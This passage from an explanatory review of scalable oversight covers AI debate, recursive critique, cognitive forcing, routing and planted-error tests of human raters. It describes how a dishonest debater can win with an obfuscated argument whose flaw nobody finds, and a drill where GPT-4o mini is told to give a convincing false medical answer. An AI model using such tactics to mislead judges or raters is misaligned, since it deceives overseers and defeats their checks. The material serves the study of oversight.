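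The contrast between the groups is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that a nine-point gap in final scores could easily arise by chance. No subject expert had checked the statements. Across the debate group and a second group that read the same kind of debate, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right only 75% of the time. Still, the debate group's improvement is some evidence that debate can help people who lack knowledge, not just those who lack access to a document. Carro and colleagues also cite a similar 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which human judges improved less.

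Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A judge that knows nearly as much as the debaters has little to learn from them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on code and logic problems, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

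It is also unclear whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which a model argued with people about factual claims. When people had little confidence in their first answer, the model was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. A judge who needs a debate probably lacks that confidence, so the honest side's advantage would have to come from its replies to the dishonest side, which these experiments did not include.

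### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater can expose a false argument only by finding its flaw. AISI describes earlier OpenAI experiments in which dishonest human debaters won by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments. To deal with the ambiguity, Barnes and Christiano (2020) proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't change its definitions to suit them. This doesn't help against an obfuscated argument if neither debater can locate the flaw.

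For example, suppose two models debate whether a 600-digit number is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). The number is the product of two large primes. The honest debater knows from a fast mathematical test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and finding them could take vastly more computing. The judge understands division but not the test.

The dishonest debater says that the number is prime and splits this into two claims, that no divisor lies in the lower half of the possible range and that none lies in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the disputed half again. After ten rounds, the honest debater has about one chance in 1,000 of having guessed correctly every time. After about 1,000 rounds, a single possible divisor remains. The judge tries it, finds that it doesn't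 divide the number, and sides with the dishonest debater.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument of this kind, because an honest debater defending a real prime could make the same argument. Cross-examining the dishonest debater doesn't help either, because it doesn't know where the divisor is.

Theorists have tried to change the rules of debate so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, a prover splits its claim into parts and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then show that one of the estimates is wrong. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw in its own argument is will struggle to do this.

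Prover-estimator debate works only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates change slightly. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be right. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right instead of certain, the probability that they are all right falls from 100% to 37%. An honest debater would need a more stable argument for a true conclusion, and there may not be one. AISI notes that researchers may be unable to prove that a method is stable, and has called for tests of prover-estimator debate with human participants.

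### Is it easier to judge a critique than an answer?

Another proposal is to have people judge critiques of critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest that each level of critique is easier to judge than the one below, much as a manager can review a report without redoing the work.

They tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions directly. At the first level of critique, participants read two answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the second level they also read two critiques, and at the third they also read two critiques of those critiques. In some experiments, people wrote all the answers and critiques that participants read. In others, which used harder questions, a smaller or larger version of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 wrote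 them. The table shows the percentage of questions that people got right.

| Author of earlier material, subject | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| People, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Smaller model, mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Larger model, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
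| Smaller model, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Larger model, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

With material written by people, accuracy rose at every level. But a person at the third level benefits from six earlier pieces of work, so a fairer comparison is a majority vote among seven people who answer directly, which scored 85.9% in mathematics and 57.0% in English. Compared with that vote, the third level added about 8 and 10 points, not the 27 and 18 the table seems to show.

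With AI material, accuracy was lower at the third level than at the second in three of the four experiments, by one to three questions out of 64. Differences this small don't show that judging became harder, but they give little reason to think that it keeps getting easier. More encouragingly, people usually did slightly better than the model had at the previous level, although they did slightly worse in two of the 12 comparisons.

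Wen, Lou and colleagues also left out questions that the model always answered correctly or always got wrong, which removed the cases in which every answer and critique might share the same mistake. A separate test with AI critics suggests these cases could be serious. When one Qwen model read two correct answers, it gave the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but when it read two wrong ones, it did so only 1.1% of the time. People with their own knowledge might do better, but the experiments with AI material mostly didn't test this.

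### Did the judge find the real flaw?

Nearly all these experiments score only the judge's verdict, not the reason for it. A judge who rejects a broken program because of an invented bug counts as correct, and so does one who sides with the right debater only because that debater sounded more confident. Neither way of judging is likely to work on harder problems.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that researchers can use to test for this. They contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, and experts have marked or described the errors in most of the flawed ones. Researchers can therefore test both whether a judge, critic or debater recognises that a solution is wrong and whether they can explain why. Models that are similar at the first task can differ at the second. On difficult science questions,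 GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as some stronger models but was worse at identifying the error.

In the hardest test, arguments reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the faulty reasoning 40% of the time, and human experts 26% of the time. The test itself may explain some of the difficulty, since experts often disagreed about how to describe the errors. But if experts also miss faulty reasoning when its conclusion is right, a debate could reward a model for bad arguments even when the judge's verdicts are accurate.

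## How can raters' independent judgement be protected and tested?

Critics and debates change what raters read. Developers can also change when raters see an AI's answer, or send them only the outputs that the AI is likely to get wrong. To test whether these methods work, developers need a way to measure how many errors raters still catch.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means stopping people from quickly accepting an answer so that they think the case through. One version makes raters commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. A rater checking the hospital's booking program would write down "probably broken, 60% sure" before opening the critique.

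Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. With forcing, people either answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient, with the last row calculated from the other two.

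| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

People with forcing corrected over three times as many of the AI's errors as people who saw the advice immediately, but only a little over half as many as people with no AI. Average accuracy hardly changed because forcing also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers, a drawback Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out. The three versions of forcing did equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting half a minute.

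The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A developer who chooses the display raters prefer may therefore choose a harmful one.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested only the effect of showing people an AI's assessment before or after they gave their own judgement. In one of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases. A supposed AI system assessed the defendant's guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. The wrong assessment reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before giving their own judgement.

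Officials often see a system's assessment before forming their own, which is the more harmful order. Agudo and colleagues describe a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials only have to confirm or change its assessment. They disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend.

### When judging first does not help

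Results were less encouraging in a randomised study of 48 physicians, who classified heart sounds with an AI's help while researchers lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. The study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, and Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) summarises it.

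In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. These figures are therefore also correction rates. The groups probably had about 24 people each, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that judging first protects people when an AI fails badly.

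The task may explain part of the difference from the meal experiment. In the final block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, which probably made the physicians' first judgements less reliable. Committing to a judgement can't protect much if the judgement is poor. Recchia and colleagues' participants also recorded an estimate before reading GPT-4's answer, but the estimate was close to a guess, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. They might have done better if they had finished their research before seeing the answer.

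Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on predictions of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some studies have found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

Having raters judge before they see the AI's answer can also delay good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a GPT-4 system's diagnosis either before or after they gave their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Nobody planted errors in the AI's answers, and the AI alone scored higher than either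 group, so physicians could usually do better by taking its advice.

In the same trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs that it did not. An assistant that has read the rater's answer may repeat it, and the rater will then mistake the agreement for confirmation. Developers can prevent this by running the assistant on the case before giving it the rater's answer.

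Having raters judge before they see the AI's advice records what they thought on their own, even when it doesn't improve their final answers. A developer can use these first answers as independent votes and see which mistakes appeared only after the advice.

### Warning raters about particular answers

A nudge is a cue that steers people's choices without restricting them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial by Qazi's team, whose earlier trial found that wrong ChatGPT advice misled doctors trained to use AI. In the new trial, seventy-two physicians, also trained to use AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

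Half of the physicians also received a two-part nudge. They learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and they saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each.

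This gain is useful, and roughly half the size of the loss that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial. But the traffic light is also AI advice, and physicians may have deferred to three models instead of one. It can warn them only about errors that those models detect. The models may detect errors that researchers insert into ChatGPT's answers more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which they may also make. The trial also tested the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so it can't show whether the figure helped.

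The way a developer words an AI's error rate may affect how much the AI influences raters. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people the same information about an AI's mistakes, worded as either its accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error reduced the AI's influence more. However, a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it may also make raters reject good ones.

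*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested another way to keep people thinking, by showing them only part of an explanation. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in a second, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On tasks like these, a full solution probably makes a mistake easy to see, so hiding part of it gives the rater less to check.

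### Learning when to defer

Routing protects independent judgement differently, by giving people the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. The simplest router sends a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence is below a cut-off. In learning to defer, developers also train the system on records of human decisions, so that it can predict where people do well. It then defers to the person when:

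chance that the person is right > chance that the AI is right

Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right about a program and a rater has a 95% chance. A confidence cut-off of 80% would leave the program to the AI, while a system that had learned to defer would send it to the rater. To learn when to defer, the system needs human judgements on many cases with known answers, and its predictions about raters can be wrong if they behave differently once it is in use.

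*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied how people's behaviour changes. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for instance, 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true. Participants could also search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

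People were right 73.5% of the time, and copying GPT-4o would have given 73.3%. The averages are similar, but people did better than GPT-4o in some cases and worse in others. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people relied on it too little and would have done better to follow it.

The main cause was people's overconfidence in their own research. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study, by contrast, professional radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight, so experts may need different help.

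People also put in less effort when the AI's rating seemed more certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. Overall, seeing GPT-4o's probabilities reduced their effort by about a tenth, but this did little harm to the quality of their own judgements.

In the second stage, the researchers tested several policies on new participants.

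| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the last policy, in which GPT-4o decides unless its probability is between 33% and 69%. But showing people the probability on those uncertain statements added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues' more practised fact-checkers gained just as little from seeing evidence when a router sent them the uncertain cases. If help adds so little on uncertain cases, a developer can let raters work on them alone, which keeps their judgements independent with almost no loss in performance.

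The experiment also shows why a router needs to allow for people judging differently when they know the AI's assessment. Based on people's accuracy when working alone, a standard router would have predicted that they would be right on 61% of the statements GPT-4o rated as probably false. When they knew GPT-4o's assessment, they were right on 73%.

Better models leave people with less to add. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures probably understate Sol's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers examined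 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Routing by confidence has a serious weakness as a safeguard, because no human checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. Shi and colleagues' routers let such errors through even when human raters would have caught them. The policy also treats approving an unsafe output as no worse than rejecting a safe one. A developer who uses routing would also need to send human raters a random sample of the confident cases, without showing them the AI's answers.

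### Planting errors

None of these methods reliably prevents over-reliance, so developers need to test their own raters. They can plant known errors among real outputs and count how many the raters catch.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this for workplaces. A reliance drill deliberately makes an AI's advice worse to see whether people follow it, much like the fake scam emails companies already send employees. An organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk. After the drill, it checks for any harm, then warns or retrains people who missed the mistake.

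In one demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4o mini to give a convincing false answer to a medical question. The model attributed a sign of a hole in the heart to a narrowed valve. In a hospital, a drill might add a medical error to one in every thousand emails that an AI drafts for doctors, and block those emails from being sent. Some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for drills outside training exercises.

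Drills can also make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or prompt them to switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues suggest explaining each drill afterwards, and propose a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance. Their paper reports no results.

A failed drill also doesn't prove over-reliance, because a doctor who misses a planted error might have made the same mistake unaided. The following procedure, which combines reliance drills with lessons from the experiments above, adds a comparison without the advice:

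1. Experts collect outputs that they know to be right and plant errors in some of them. They keep the errors that the assistant misses, and leave enough sound outputs that nobody can do well by rejecting everything.
2. Each rater judges every output alone and records a verdict and a confidence level.
3. A random half of the raters then see the assistant's help. The other half get the same amount of time to reconsider without it, because a second look can change a judgement by itself.
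4. Everyone gives a final verdict and confidence level. The researchers compare the two groups' correction rates, and their accuracy on outputs that the assistant judged correctly.
5. The researchers compare the assisted raters with pure deference, which means accepting the assistant's verdict every time.

If raters normally see the AI's help immediately, the test should include a third group that also sees it immediately, since judging before seeing it may change how people respond.

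To compare assisted raters with pure deference, suppose the assistant is right on 80 of every 100 outputs in normal use. Assisted raters agree with it on 90% of those and correct 21% of its errors. They fix about four of its 20 errors but wrongly overrule it on eight other outputs, so they score about 76%, while copying the assistant would have scored 80%. Researchers should use the assistant's normal accuracy here, because planting errors makes mistakes more common in the test than in real work.

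### How many planted errors does a test need?

In Shi and colleagues' study, the correction rate fell from about 37% to 21% when raters saw a list of candidate answers. A test should have a good chance of detecting a fall that large. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If p1 and p2 are the two correction rates, the number of planted errors needed in each condition is approximately:

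n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.84 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. With p1 = 0.37 and p2 = 0.21, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.399 / 0.0256, or about 120 errors per condition. Detecting a fall half as large, from 37% to 29%, takes about 540 errors per condition.

When six raters judge the same planted bug, they will often all catch it or all miss it, so their judgements carry less information than judgements of six different bugs. If m raters judge each bug and their judgements have correlation r, the test needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many judgements as it would if they were all independent. With six raters per bug and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the test needs about 240 judgements of 40 different bugs in each condition, instead of about 120 independent judgements. Researchers also have to allow for the correlation between judgements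 by the same rater.

It is also hard to choose how often to plant errors. At one error per thousand emails, doctors would have to handle 120,000 emails in each condition for the test to include 120 errors. At one in five, the test would be much quicker, but the doctors would soon learn to expect errors and might check more carefully than they do in normal work.

The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that models make. Litvak's first batch of errors in psychology papers was too easy to catch, and raters could likewise score well by catching crude mistakes while missing persuasive ones. Researchers should also include any real errors that the assistant missed and experts later confirmed.

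The main limit of such tests, whatever their sample size, is that people can plant an error only where someone knows the right answer. The planted error may still be very hard to find. An engineer can change one figure in a million-line log and know where it is, even if no rater would ever spot it. But nobody can plant a realistic mistake in reasoning that no expert can judge. If raters catch most of the bugs planted in the hospital's booking program, the hospital has good reason to trust them with similar bugs. It would have much less reason to trust the same raters' approval of an argument that a new AI model is safe, if no expert could tell a sound version from a flawed one.
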